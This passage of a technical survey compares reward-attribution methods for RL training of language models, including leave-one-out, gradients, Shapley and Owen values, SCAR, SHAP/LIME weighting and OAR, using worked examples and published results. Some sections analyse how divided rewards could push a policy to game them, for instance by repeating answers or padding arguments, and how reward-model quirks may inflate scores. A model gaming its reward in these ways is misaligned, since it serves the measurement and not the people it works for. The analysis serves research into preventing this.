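Leave-one-out drops from a perfect result to the worst one. It gives no credit for stating the answer, so it can't predict the loss of 2 points when both S1 and S2 are missing. The example deliberately uses sentences that depend on each other, and leave-one-out may do better on real responses. Still, the example shows that a removal method can do badly on this test. The test is easier for methods such as LIME, which already fit their scores to random combinations.

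Removing random combinations of parts still leaves gaps in the text. A natural edit avoids this by having a person or another model rewrite one sentence so that it drops its claim but still reads normally. The test then compares the change in reward with the sentence's score. Planted rules also avoid the problem, because the tester knows the correct answer before removing anything.

However, every edit favors some attribution methods over others. Tests that make small changes to embeddings favor gradients, and tests that replace sentences with ones sampled from the policy favor resampling. It is sensible to use the edit closest to the scores' intended use, which for training means substituting other text that the policy might have written.

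### Gradients against leave-one-out on language models

The best-known early comparison is a side result in *Attention is not Explanation*, where Jain and Wallace (2019) asked whether attention weights show which words matter to a classifier. They used LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, on sentiment, news, medical notes, question answering and sentence-pair inference. They measured agreement by Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that two methods rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

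Attention weights agreed only weakly with leave-one-out scores, averaging from 0.05 to 0.44 depending on the dataset. Gradients agreed with leave-one-out better, by more than 0.2 on average, on every dataset except the inference one. Since attention averaged about 0.3, gradients probably reached roughly 0.5, which means that gradients and leave-one-out put about three out of four word pairs in the same order.

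Two design choices limit how far these results apply to reward attribution. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients but let them change when they removed a word, which may have lowered the agreement. They also ignored the signs of both sets of scores, so their figures don't show whether gradients can distinguish a word that raises the output from one that lowers it. They note that many irrelevant words add noise to the correlation. Long responses have the same problem, so it is useful to also compare the top-ranked tokens alone.

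Comparisons on generative models are more recent but less direct. Zhao and Shan's results suggest that the quality of gradient scores varies greatly between model families. Gradient times embedding was close to random on the OPT models and far better than random on the GPT models. Model size made less difference than model family. In the keep-only test, gradient times embedding was slightly worse than random on five of the six models. A good result on one reward model is therefore a poor predictor of the result on another with a different base model.

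*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) ran removal and keep-only tests on gradient times input, a gradient version of Shapley values, occlusion, LIME and ReAGent. It covered six language models but only seven prompts, too few to show which method is best. AttriBoT's advantage over gradient norms doesn't show this either, because gradient norms don't estimate the effect of any particular replacement.

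No published work, including Wu and colleagues' work on P2T, appears to compare gradient scores with exact leave-one-out scores on a modern reward model. Evidence from classifiers and language models makes moderate agreement plausible, but we can't use it to estimate the level of agreement for reward models.

### What the impossibility results rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved limits on what certain scores can reveal. Its main theorem covers methods with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the total change. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used version of Shapley values, have both properties.

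The theorem concerns someone who uses a feature's score to decide between two hypotheses about the model near the actual input, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". Sensitivity is the chance of choosing the second hypothesis when it is true, and specificity is the chance of keeping the first when that one is true, each for the least favorable model. The result is

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

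So a rule with a worst-case accuracy of 90% on falling outputs has a worst-case accuracy of at most 10% on rising outputs. Guessing at random without using the scores does equally well.

The proof uses counterexamples. The model's output can follow any curve near the feature's actual value. Integrated gradients also depends on the curve farther away, along the path to the baseline, so changing it there can produce any score without changing the part near the actual value. Two models can therefore have opposite slopes at the input and identical scores. The proof assumes that the baseline lies outside the region near the actual value and that the class of models is rich enough to contain such curves, which is true of ordinary neural networks.

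The theorem assumes continuous inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof extends to discrete ones with more than a few possible values. A sentence that is either present or absent has only two, so the theorem doesn't directly cover Shapley values over whole sentences, nor does it cover replacing a token with the baseline itself. A similar ambiguity exists in those cases, however. Take the reward

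R = 1 + z1 + z2 + 1.5·z3 + 1.5·z4.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give the sentences scores of 1, 1, 1.5 and 1.5, as in the original example. But removing S1 now lowers the reward by 1 point instead of 0, and removing S3 lowers it by 1.5 points instead of 3. It is therefore impossible to distinguish the two rewards from these scores alone.

A positive integrated-gradients score therefore does not reliably show that strengthening a token slightly would raise the reward, nor does a score of zero show that the token has no effect on it. Even for simple curves of the form a·xⁿ − x with a random a, Bilodeau and colleagues found conditions under which the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time.

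Several uses of these scores remain valid despite the theorem. Dividing a total into shares that add up doesn't require any claim about slopes. A leave-one-out score measures the effect of an edit that someone actually made. The theorem is also about the worst case, so a ranking that predicts the effects of edits well on a particular reward model is still useful for that model, although the predictions need testing. The plain gradient is exempt from the theorem because it correctly detects whether the output responds to sufficiently small changes. This helps little with text, since moving an embedding slightly doesn't produce another word.

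Experiments suggest that the problem isn't confined to contrived models. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For 20 examples per dataset, they checked the scores against the effect of small changes to single features. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and two other local methods were sometimes much better on tabular data, but no method beat guessing on images. None of the data was text. Testing with small changes also favors local methods, though the results were similar when the changes covered up to half of a feature's range in either direction.

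Their remedy is to evaluate the model repeatedly, which can take many evaluations when the features are continuous. In one example with ten pixels, detecting over 90% of the cases where a 5% change matters takes about 20,000 evaluations. Testing is easier with text, because measuring the effect of one specific edit takes only one additional evaluation.

### Components that seem to carry the score

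The most direct test of attribution on reward models divides the score among parts of the network. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, started from the final linear layer, which computes the reward by multiplying the last token's internal state by a vector w and adding a constant. The network has 32 layers, each with an attention block and an MLP (a block that processes each position separately). The last token's state is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of these 64 components, so multiplying each term by w gives its contribution to the reward.

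Nadaf applied this to two reward models with 8 billion parameters, Skywork and ArmoRM, using about 695 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. By this measure, the score came mainly from the end of the network. For both models, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs in each of three categories. In Skywork, other late MLPs were among the top ten almost as often, while in ArmoRM the remaining contributions were spread more widely.

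Applying w to the state after each layer gave similar results. On Skywork, the gap between the preferred and rejected responses reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the layers. On ArmoRM, which combines 19 separate objectives, it reached half its final size between 64% and 78% of the way through, with much more variation between pairs.

Nadaf then ran the reward model on the preferred response, replacing one component's output with its output on the rejected response, and measured how much the reward changed. If the components with the largest contributions also changed the reward most, the rankings by contribution and by change in reward would agree. The table gives the Spearman correlation between these rankings over the 64 components.

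| Category | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Four of the six correlations are negative, and three of those four are statistically significant, although the paper's text says three are negative and two of them significant. For helpfulness on Skywork, the last three MLPs contributed the most, with 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points. Swapping the first MLP had the largest effect (30.31), followed by the second MLP (11.53) and the first attention block (6.09), while swapping the late MLPs had almost no effect.

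Nadaf explains this by redundancy, because parallel paths can compensate for a late component but nothing can repair damage in an early one. That can't be the reason for the last MLP, because only a rescaling step and the final linear layer come after it. If its 5.60 points are its contribution to one response, it may have contributed about as much to the other, so swapping would change little. If they are the difference between its contributions to the two responses, swapping should have moved the reward by about that amount. A near-zero effect would then point to a problem with the swap, perhaps caused by responses of different lengths.

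The early-layer effects are also questionable. Preferred and rejected responses in this category differed by 6.4 points on average, so a swap that changes the reward by 30 points has probably put the network into a state that neither response would produce. Each correlation also comes from a single pair of responses, because testing all 64 components took about 30 minutes per pair. The ranking by contributions is therefore unproven as a guide to causes, but the experiment doesn't firmly establish the opposite ranking either.

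None of this tests scores for words or sentences. A method could be wrong about which layers matter and still correctly identify the sentence that earned the reward, or the other way round.

### A sample that would settle it for one reward model

The missing comparison needs little compute, because measuring the true effect of one part of a response takes one run of the reward model. *LoRIF* (2026) provides a useful precedent from research on which training examples influenced a model. It chose 50 examples at random for removal before computing any attribution scores, so the test was not limited to examples that a method had already ranked highly. It then calculated a Spearman correlation for each query and averaged over queries, which avoids comparing scores on different scales. Measuring the true effects in that study took 2,550 training runs.

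Suppose a developer takes 200 responses from the policy that is about to be trained, covering low and high rewards. The test could use these copies:

| Copies to score | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 30 random tokens per response, each replaced by the null token | 6,000 | Error of the gradient estimate |
| 20 random combinations of sentences per response, each leaving out half | 4,000 | Prediction of edits that leave-one-out never made |
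| 5 fluent rewrites of single sentences per response | 1,000 | Prediction of natural edits |
| 5 repeats of each unaltered response, in different batches | 1,000 | Size of the rounding noise |

A training step with 256 prompts and eight responses to each involves scoring 2,048 responses, so scoring these 12,000 copies takes about as much reward-model time as six steps. With 30 tokens, chance alone shifts a single response's correlation by about 0.19. Even if the true correlation also varies between responses by about 0.25, the average over 200 responses has an error of only about 0.02.

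The results would show what to fix. If gradients match the effects of null-token replacement but not those of the rewrites, the gradient estimate is accurate and the null token is a poor substitute for real alternatives. If they don't match null-token replacement either, the reward is too curved for a single gradient to estimate the change. Simple baselines, such as a token's position or the size of its embedding, should go through the same tests, since a gradient score that can't beat them doesn't justify the extra computation of a backward pass.

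Which test results matter depends on how training will use the scores. Grad2Reward needs the signed scores in the right order and at a sensible scale, while P2T needs only correct relative sizes. The developer should also repeat the test on responses from later in training, because by then the policy will be writing text that the original sample didn't contain.

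## When parts depend on one another

When one part's effect depends on another part, leave-one-out scores can be exact and still be a poor measure of what each part contributes. The scores of 0, 0, 3 and 3 in the four-sentence example show two ways this happens.

The answer S1 and its repetition S2 are redundant, so removing either one alone doesn't change the reward, and both get a leave-one-out score of zero. Yet they are the only sentences that answer the question, and removing both lowers the reward by 2 points. The premise S3 and the conclusion S4 add to the reward only when both are present, so removing either one lowers it by 3 points. Each therefore gets a score of 3, for a total of 6, although the whole argument adds only 3 points.

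A single gradient gives the same four scores, so it fixes neither problem. Both problems arise because the gradient estimates the wrong quantity for dividing the reward. Curvature within one part isn't the cause, since the estimates are exact here.

### Measuring the interaction of two parts

The interaction of parts i and j is the amount by which their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects:

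interaction = R(all) − R(without i) − R(without j) + R(without both).

| Pair | R(all) | Without the first | Without the second | Without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 and S2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| S3 and S4 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | +3 |
| S1 and S3 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Leave-one-out gives a pair of parts too little credit when they overlap (a negative interaction) and too much when they depend on each other (a positive interaction). The drop in reward from removing both parts equals the sum of their leave-one-out scores minus the interaction. This gives 0 + 0 − (−2) = 2 for S1 and S2, and 3 + 3 − 3 = 3 for S3 and S4.

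These errors can partly cancel, so a sum close to the correct total doesn't show that the parts are independent. The four leave-one-out scores add up to 6 instead of 5 because one pair's total is 2 points too low and the other's is 3 points too high.

Once the leave-one-out scores are known, testing a pair takes one more run of the reward model. But a response of 20 sentences has 190 pairs, and one of 400 tokens has 79,800, so it makes sense to test only the pairs that seem likely to depend on each other. Good candidates are sentences with similar wording, sentences joined by words such as "so" or "therefore", and any sentence that looks important but has a leave-one-out score near zero.

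Testing pairs isn't enough if the response states the answer three times. Removing one or two of the statements still leaves the answer in place, so the reward doesn't change and every pair has an interaction of 0. Removing all three lowers the reward by 2 points. When several sentences have the same meaning, the best approach is to remove them together and score them as a single part. This gives the group a clear score but doesn't show how to divide it among the sentences.

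An interaction is also noisier than a leave-one-out score because it combines four rewards instead of two. If each reward has an independent random error of size s, the typical error is 2s for an interaction and about 1.4s for a leave-one-out score.

Odd-looking text causes a different kind of error. Suppose the reward model subtracts p points from any text with a gap, however many gaps it has. Two unrelated sentences then have an interaction of p instead of 0, so each appears to need the other. If the model instead subtracts p points for every gap, the penalties cancel and the interaction is correct. Measuring the interaction between randomly chosen pairs of sentences shows how large a value can arise without real dependence.

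A gradient version of this test uses the mixed second derivative, which measures how much the slope for one part changes as another part's dial moves. For S3 and S4 it is 3, which matches the interaction. For S1 and S2 it is 0, because lowering both dials slightly from 1 still leaves more than enough to earn the 2 points. The second derivative at the actual response can therefore miss redundancy completely.

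### Negation

Interactions are often strong between neighbouring words. Suppose a user asks about a harmless spider, and the reward model scores the four possible versions of a phrase as follows:

| Text | Reward |
|---|---|
| Neither word | 0 |
| "not" | 0 |
| "dangerous" | −2 |
| "not dangerous" | 1 |

Removing "not" changes the reward from 1 to −2, and removing "dangerous" changes it from 1 to 0. The methods divide the phrase's 1 point very differently:

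| Method | "not" | "dangerous" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefix difference | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Leave-one-out gives "dangerous" a positive score because the word completes a correct statement when "not" is present. The Shapley value is negative because it also counts the case in which "dangerous" appears without "not" and lowers the reward by 2 points. Each score is a correct average over some set of edits, but someone who used them to judge the word itself would draw opposite conclusions from the two.

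The leave-one-out scores of the two words add up to 4, but removing the whole phrase lowers the reward by only 1. So the scores of a sentence's tokens do not generally add up to the score of the sentence. It is safer to measure a sentence's contribution by removing the whole sentence. The gradient methods described earlier can have the same error, because they score a sentence by summing over its tokens.

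### Averaging over every order

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Imagine starting from an empty response and adding the parts one at a time in a random order. Each part receives the amount by which the reward rises when it arrives, and its Shapley value is the average of that amount over all orders. If there are N parts, and v(S) is the reward when only the parts in the set S are present, then

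φ_i = sum over every set S that leaves out i of [|S|!(N − |S| − 1)!/N!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before part i.

In the example, S1 adds 2 points in the half of all orders where it comes before S2 and nothing in the other half, so its average is 1. The same reasoning gives S2 a value of 1. S3 adds 3 points if S4 is already there and nothing otherwise, so it averages 1.5, as does S4. The four values add up to 5 and match those from integrated gradients.

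As Cao and colleagues note, Shapley values are the only division with four properties:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Parts that make equal contributions get equal shares.
- A part that never changes the reward gets nothing.
- If the reward is a sum of two rewards, each part's share is the sum of its shares of the two.

Calculating the values exactly requires scoring every subset of the parts, which means 16 subsets for four sentences and over a million for 20. The usual alternative is to sample random orders. For 20 sentences, each order requires 19 new scores, since all orders share the empty response and the full one. A hundred orders take about 1,900 scores, compared with 21 for leave-one-out. S3's contribution is either 0 or 3 in each order, so its estimated value has a standard error of 0.15 after 100 random orders. Halving that error takes 400 orders.

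If parts interact only in pairs, averaging the contributions from any one order and its reverse gives the exact result with fewer scores, because each part in a pair comes first exactly once. In the example, the order S1, S2, S3, S4 gives contributions of 2, 0, 0 and 3, and the reverse order gives 0, 2, 3 and 0, so the averages are 1, 1, 1.5 and 1.5. For 20 sentences this takes 40 scores, about twice as many as leave-one-out. The averages are no longer exact when three or more parts depend on one another, but comparing several such pairs of orders shows how much this affects the result.

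### What Shapley values leave unsolved

Treating equal parts equally is a drawback when one part repeats another. S1 and S2 get 1 point each, although an editor would keep the answer and cut the repetition. If the response stated the answer three times, each statement would get two thirds of a point. The formula doesn't account for which sentence came first. Prefix differences do, and they give S2 nothing, but they also give nothing to the premise S3.

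The values also depend on where we cut the text. Suppose we cut S4 into two halves, and the argument earns its 3 points only if S3 and both halves are present. Each part then gets 1 point, so S4's total rises from 1.5 to 2 and S3's value drops from 1.5 to 1, although the response hasn't changed. Cutting the text into words can therefore give a sentence with many necessary words more credit than an equally necessary short one.

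Most of the texts the method scores are also badly broken. When parts are added in a random order, the number already present before a given part is equally likely to be anything from 0 to N − 1. For a response of 20 sentences, a quarter of the comparisons add a sentence to a text with fewer than five sentences, often from scattered places. Leave-one-out removes only one sentence at a time, so its texts are much closer to what the reward model saw in training. *SSVPO*, a 2026 method for mathematical reasoning, also measures each step's marginal contribution by reordering the steps, which raises the question of how a scorer treats a conclusion that comes before its premise.

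Nath, Bagheri Garakani and colleagues (2026), in *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization*, avoid most broken texts by scoring only groups of neighbouring phrases. They train models to rewrite shoppers' search queries. The reward is NDCG, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how near the top the search engine ranks relevant products. A phrase's value is its average effect on the reward when it is added to either end of a group next to it. If the maximum group size is fixed, the number of groups to score grows in proportion to the number of phrases.

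They argue that SCAR needs a reward model that can score partial responses, which standard preference models can't do. A search engine can score part of a query because a few words make an ordinary query. When they allowed groups with gaps, NDCG fell to 0.113, compared with 0.782 for the best setting without gaps. They attribute the drop to credit being spread over unrelated phrases. But the cause remains uncertain, because this is a single comparison and a search engine should tolerate a missing phrase better than most reward models do.

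Restricting the groups also distorts the division. In the four-sentence example, if the empty group counts as a possible starting point, the formula gives S1 to S4 values of 0.5, 1.5, 0.75 and 2.25. S2, which only repeats the answer in S1, gets three times as much as S1. This happens because every non-empty group that S1 can join already contains S2, so S1 almost never adds anything, while S2 can also join groups that start with S3. If three sentences in a row are all needed to earn any reward, the middle one gets nothing, because the formula never adds it to a group that already contains the other two.

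### SCAR

In SCAR, Cao and colleagues use Shapley values as training rewards and choose the size of the parts according to the length of the response. They can divide very short responses into tokens and long ones into sentences. For responses in between, they use a program that analyses grammar to group the tokens into phrases.

To score a subset, they leave its parts in their original order and fill the other positions with blanks. Ideally, they say, the policy would write the missing parts around the fixed subset, and the reward would be averaged over many samples. That would give the reward model normal text, but it would require generating new text for every subset.

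SCAR reduces the number of subsets by using Owen values, a variant of Shapley values that considers only orders that keep each group together. When SCAR works out the share of a word in one phrase, it includes or excludes each of the other phrases as a whole. According to Cao and colleagues, this cuts the number of scores from 2^N to one that grows with the square of N. Grouping also fixes the problem of where to cut. If the two halves of S4 form a group, they get 0.75 each and S3 keeps its 1.5.

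SCAR assigns each part's value as a reward at the part's last token. The setting α is the fraction of the reward divided in this way, and the rest stays at the end of the response. Cao and colleagues trained with PPO and used α = 0.8 for two tasks and 1.0 for summarisation.

In one SCAR example, a small model continues a film review that begins "While some scenes were". SCAR gives "powerful" 2.2 points and "moving" 4.0, and gives negative scores to words in "disturbing to sit through". Credit based on attention weights goes mostly to the end of the sentence, including the full stop.

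The three tasks were writing positive film reviews with GPT-2 small, summarising Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model, and giving helpful answers with a 7-billion-parameter model. One of SCAR's authors, Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, lists the average test rewards over five training runs:

| Task | Undivided reward | Reward spread evenly over tokens | Attention weights | SCAR |
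|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 8.48 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 2.85 | 4.35 |
| Helpful answers | 6.93 | 6.17 | 6.59 | 7.31 |

SCAR has the highest reward on every task. Even spreading is a useful control because it gives rewards throughout the response without any attribution. On film reviews, it accounts for over a third of SCAR's gain over the undivided reward. On summaries it adds almost nothing, and on helpful answers it does worse than the undivided reward, so SCAR's lead on those tasks must come from something other than giving rewards earlier. SCAR's lead over attention weights on film reviews is uncertain because the attention results varied between runs by 1.60. On helpful answers, the reported variation is at most 0.01 for every method, which is surprisingly little for reinforcement learning.

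Other language models then compared the trained models' responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred SCAR's summaries to those from the undivided reward in 61.2% of comparisons and to those from attention weights in 60.3%. On the helpfulness task, GPT-4 Turbo preferred SCAR's answers to those from the same two alternatives in 56.3% and 54.9% of comparisons, respectively. With 1,000 responses per task, these results are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

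The judges nevertheless saw a smaller improvement in summaries than the rewards suggest. SCAR's summaries scored an average of 2.75 points more than their rivals. If every pair had this gap, the Bradley-Terry formula would predict a 94% preference for SCAR. For helpful answers, the gap of 0.38 gives a prediction of 59%, which is close to the judge's 56.3%. Attention weights also raised the summary reward by 1.25 points over the undivided reward, yet the judges preferred SCAR's summaries to those from either method by almost the same margin. Part of the extra reward for summaries may therefore reflect quirks of the reward model, which agreed with people on only about 74% of held-out comparisons.

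Computation was the main obstacle to using single tokens as parts. On summaries, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours with tokens and 7 with phrases, and the rewards were similar. In the same GPU time, SCAR with phrases reached higher rewards than the other methods, but SCAR with tokens fell behind attention weights. These comparisons use one run per method. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that SCAR doesn't suit programs that check only a final answer, because such programs can't meaningfully score a partial solution.

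### SHAP and LIME scores with tuned weights

SCAR uses its scores directly, whereas Koo and colleagues, in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, treat attribution scores as noisy and tune how much weight to give them. Their scores come from SHAP and LIME. SHAP estimates Shapley values, again using Owen values. LIME masks random tokens in copies of the response, scores the copies, and fits a linear formula to the results, using each token's coefficient as its attribution score.

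A softmax turns the scores into positive shares s_t that add up to 1. With SHAP alone, token t receives w1 × s_t × R, and the undivided reward has weight w2 = 1 − w1. Including LIME or attention weights adds more terms to this mixture.

Testing each set of weights with a full training run would take too much computation, so Koo and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation. They train the policy briefly with one set of weights and measure its average reward on held-out prompts. A statistical model then predicts the reward for untried weights from the results so far, and the next trial tests a promising set. They ran 25 trials with 80 samples each, then trained a new policy using the best weights.

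The table shows some of their results on two sets of prompts. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained model to the same model before reinforcement learning, with a correction for length.

| How the reward is divided | HH-RLHF, reward | HH-RLHF, win rate | UltraFeedback, reward | UltraFeedback, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided | 5.94 | 48.7 | 4.35 | 57.6 |
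| Attention weights | 6.24 | 51.4 | 4.42 | 61.4 |
| SHAP, fixed weight | 5.91 | 54.0 | 4.46 | 53.8 |
| LIME, fixed weight | 5.86 | 54.4 | 4.46 | 59.2 |
| SHAP, tuned | 5.99 | 55.8 | 4.37 | 60.8 |
| LIME, tuned | 6.26 | 57.6 | 4.37 | 56.7 |
| SHAP and LIME, tuned | 6.58 | 56.3 | 4.51 | 64.8 |
| SHAP, LIME and attention, tuned | 5.74 | 51.0 | 4.44 | 59.6 |

The tuned mixture of SHAP and LIME had the highest reward on both HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. But SHAP with a fixed weight didn't raise the reward on HH-RLHF, and on UltraFeedback it had a lower win rate than the undivided reward. Tuning LIME improved its win rate on one set and reduced it on the other. On MT-Bench, a separate test with follow-up questions, SHAP with a fixed weight had the highest score (7.81 out of 10).

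Mixing all three kinds of score gave the worst HH-RLHF reward in the table. With perfect tuning this couldn't happen, because the optimiser could set the weight for attention to zero. Koo and colleagues explain that 25 trials were too few for so many weights. The trials were also hard to compare. Each one resumed from the best policy found so far, so a later trial could score higher only because the policy had trained for longer.

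The results on HH-RLHF are roughly comparable with SCAR's, since both teams trained 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA models for helpfulness with the same reward model. Attention weights did worse than the undivided reward in Cao and colleagues' study (6.59 against 6.93) but better in Koo and colleagues' (6.24 against 5.94). Untuned Shapley-based scores raised the reward by 0.38 in one study and lowered it by 0.03 in the other. Differences in setup therefore seem to matter about as much as the choice of attribution method.

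The softmax may also have weakened the results. It gives every token a positive share, so the Shapley values of 1.5 for "not" and −0.5 for "dangerous" become 0.88 and 0.12. The division is worse when the total reward is negative. If two tokens have Shapley values of 1 and −3, the total reward is −2 and the softmax gives them shares of 98% and 2%, so the token that raised the reward receives almost the entire penalty. Because the zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward is arbitrary, adding a constant to the reward can reverse which tokens the method favors.

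Owen values equal Shapley values when parts interact only in pairs, but not in general. Koo and colleagues state that the two are provably equal, but with S4 cut into two halves, the Shapley values were 1, 1 and 1, and the Owen values were 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75.

### Does dividing the reward change the best policy?

Paying out the reward in pieces could, in principle, teach the policy to collect pieces instead of writing good responses. If the pieces add up to the original reward, there is a simple argument that the best policy stays the same. Let r_t be the payment at token t, and suppose that for every response

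r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T = R(x, y).

A policy's expected total reward across tokens then equals its expected original reward, however the reward is divided among them. Policies therefore rank in the same order under the divided reward as under the original, and the best policy is the same. Cao and colleagues prove this for SCAR. They also subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model, but it is the same in both cases, so it doesn't affect the argument.

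The sum can differ from R(x, y) by an amount that depends only on the prompt, since this shifts every policy's total equally. Shapley values normally add up to the reward of the full response minus that of the empty one, so they meet this condition if the empty response has one fixed score per prompt. If the "empty" response is a row of blanks as long as the original, its score may vary with length, and responses of lengths at which blanks score low would then get extra reward. SCAR avoids this by defining the value of the empty response as 0.

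The argument also requires that rewards aren't discounted. With a discount of 10% per sentence, a point given at the first sentence counts in full, and a point given at the fourth counts as 0.73. Training would then favor responses that put their highly rewarded sentences early.

Chan and colleagues and Koo and colleagues rely on a different theorem, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999. It allows discounting and covers any added payment of the form

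γΦ(text after the token) − Φ(text before it),

where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the text so far. Both groups set γ to 1 and use the running total of the payments as Φ. But a token's payment depends on the complete response, including text the policy hasn't yet written. The running total is therefore not a function of the text so far, and the theorem doesn't apply as stated.

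The argument from equal totals avoids this gap in the proof, but the gap can still matter in training. PPO judges each token by the payments from that token onwards, on the assumption that nothing written later can change earlier payments. Shapley values break this assumption. Suppose the policy has written S1, will write S3 and S4, and must decide whether to insert S2:

| | Payment for S1 | Payments after S1 | Total |
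|---|---|---|---|
| With the repetition S2 | 1 | 1 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 4 | 5 |
| Without it | 2 | 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 | 5 |

The totals are equal with and without S2, so the repetition has no value. Yet the credit assigned after S1 is one point higher with S2, because S2 gets that point from a sentence the policy has already written. The update therefore encourages repetition. It would do so even if the repetition lowered the reward by half a point, since the credit after S1 would still be 3.5 with S2 and 3 without it.

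Judging every token by the total payment removes this bias, but then every token gets the same credit, so dividing the reward has no effect. Prefix differences don't have this bias, because each payment depends only on the text up to that point. It isn't known whether the bias is large in practice. SCAR's better results suggest that it didn't outweigh the benefits on those three tasks, although none of the tests measured repetition.

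Leave-one-out scores used directly as the sentences' rewards lack even the guarantee about totals, because their sum changes with the interactions. A response with only S3 and S4 has a reward of 4, but its scores sum to 3 + 3 = 6. The full response has a reward of 6, and its scores also sum to 6, because the answer and its repetition each score 0. Suppose the policy could replace S3 and S4 with a single sentence that makes a better argument, worth 4 points instead of 3. That sentence would score 4, while the two sentences of the weaker argument would still score 6 in total. In general, if b points depend on all k sentences being present, the scores for those points sum to k × b, so the policy gains by spreading an argument over as many indispensable sentences as it can.

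Adding the difference between R(x, y) and the sum of the scores to the last token's reward corrects the total, but the scores still depend on later text. In the choice about S2, the reward given after S1 would be 6 with the repetition and 4 without it, so the incentive to repeat the answer would be twice as strong as with Shapley values.

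## Training a model on the attributed reward

Attribution gives each part of a response a score, but training needs an advantage for each token. RED and SCAR pay the scores out as token rewards. Several newer methods keep GRPO's advantage A for the whole response and use the scores only to decide how strongly it applies to each token:

advantage of token t = A × w_t.

Plain GRPO sets every weight w_t to 1.

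### Turning scores into weights

Suppose four tokens have attribution scores of 3, 1, 0 and −1. The table shows the weights that five conversions produce from these scores. Each set of weights averages 1.

| Score | Signed share | Absolute share | Softmax | Softmax, capped at 2 | Half absolute share, half equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.00 | 2.40 | 3.32 | 2.00 | 1.70 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
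| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| −1 | −1.33 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.90 |

Signed shares preserve the scores best, since they keep both the ratios and the signs, but they work badly as multipliers. If the response did worse than the group average and A is −1, the tokens' advantages are −4, −1.33, 0 and +1.33. Training then discourages the most helpful token and encourages the harmful one. The weights also become very large when positive and negative scores nearly cancel. Scores of 3, −1, −1 and −0.9 add up to 0.1, so the first token would get a weight of 120.

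Absolute shares keep the relative sizes of the scores but treat a harmful token like an equally influential helpful one. A softmax keeps the order but not the ratios, so doubling every score changes the tokens' weights even though their relative influence hasn't changed. A cap limits the effect of a few extreme scores on training but also understates real differences. Mixing in equal weights has a similar effect, and it limits the damage when the scores are wrong.

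Keeping the average weight at 1 prevents a response from counting for more just because its scores are large. However, the weights then reflect only how tokens compare within one response, so a response in which no token mattered gets the same total weight as one with a decisive step.

A softmax over A times the score can handle bad responses correctly, provided the signs are right. With A = −1, the weights in the example become 0.05, 0.36, 0.97 and 2.63, so the harmful token is pushed down the most.

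### OAR: masking and gradients in the same training setup

*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (January 2026) comes closest to comparing removal and gradients as training signals. Its method, OAR, has a masking version (OAR-P) and a gradient version (OAR-G). The reward comes from a verifier that has no gradient, so both versions measure changes in the policy's own probabilities for the final answer rather than in a reward model's score.

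OAR-P replaces one token of the reasoning with a padding token and has the policy process the altered text. The token's score is

I_t = KL(P, P_t),

where P is the policy's original distribution over answer tokens and P_t is the distribution after the replacement. KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero if they are identical. A low score guarantees that the token has little effect on correctness when the rest of the reasoning stays fixed, since the probability of giving an acceptable answer can change by at most √(I_t/2). A score of 0.02 therefore allows a change of at most 10 percentage points. A high score guarantees nothing, because the probability may have moved from one wrong answer to another.

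OAR-G adds random noise to all the embeddings, computes the divergence between the clean and noisy answer distributions, and takes the gradient of that divergence. Without the noise, the gradient would be zero, because the divergence is at its minimum at the original text. A token's score is the absolute value of its gradient times its embedding.

The noise makes the scores random. When the noise is small, the gradient is proportional to it, so each score is the absolute value of a normally distributed number with mean zero. The standard deviation of a token's score over repeated draws is then about three quarters of its average, so a single draw can easily put two tokens in the wrong order.

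Both versions compress the scores with a logarithm and rescale them to run from 0 to 1 within the response. With the default settings, a token with a rescaled score of 0.4 gets a weight of 1. Below that score, the weight falls linearly to 0, and above it, rises linearly to 3. OAR then divides all the weights by their average.

The table shows average results in percent. For the two larger models, the averages combine accuracy on single attempts with the chance that at least one of 32 attempts succeeds.

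| Credit for tokens | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (GRPO) | 51.3 | 57.3 | 47.8 |
| Random weights | 51.1 | 56.8 | 47.8 |
| Bonus where the policy was uncertain | 52.5 | 57.9 | 48.9 |
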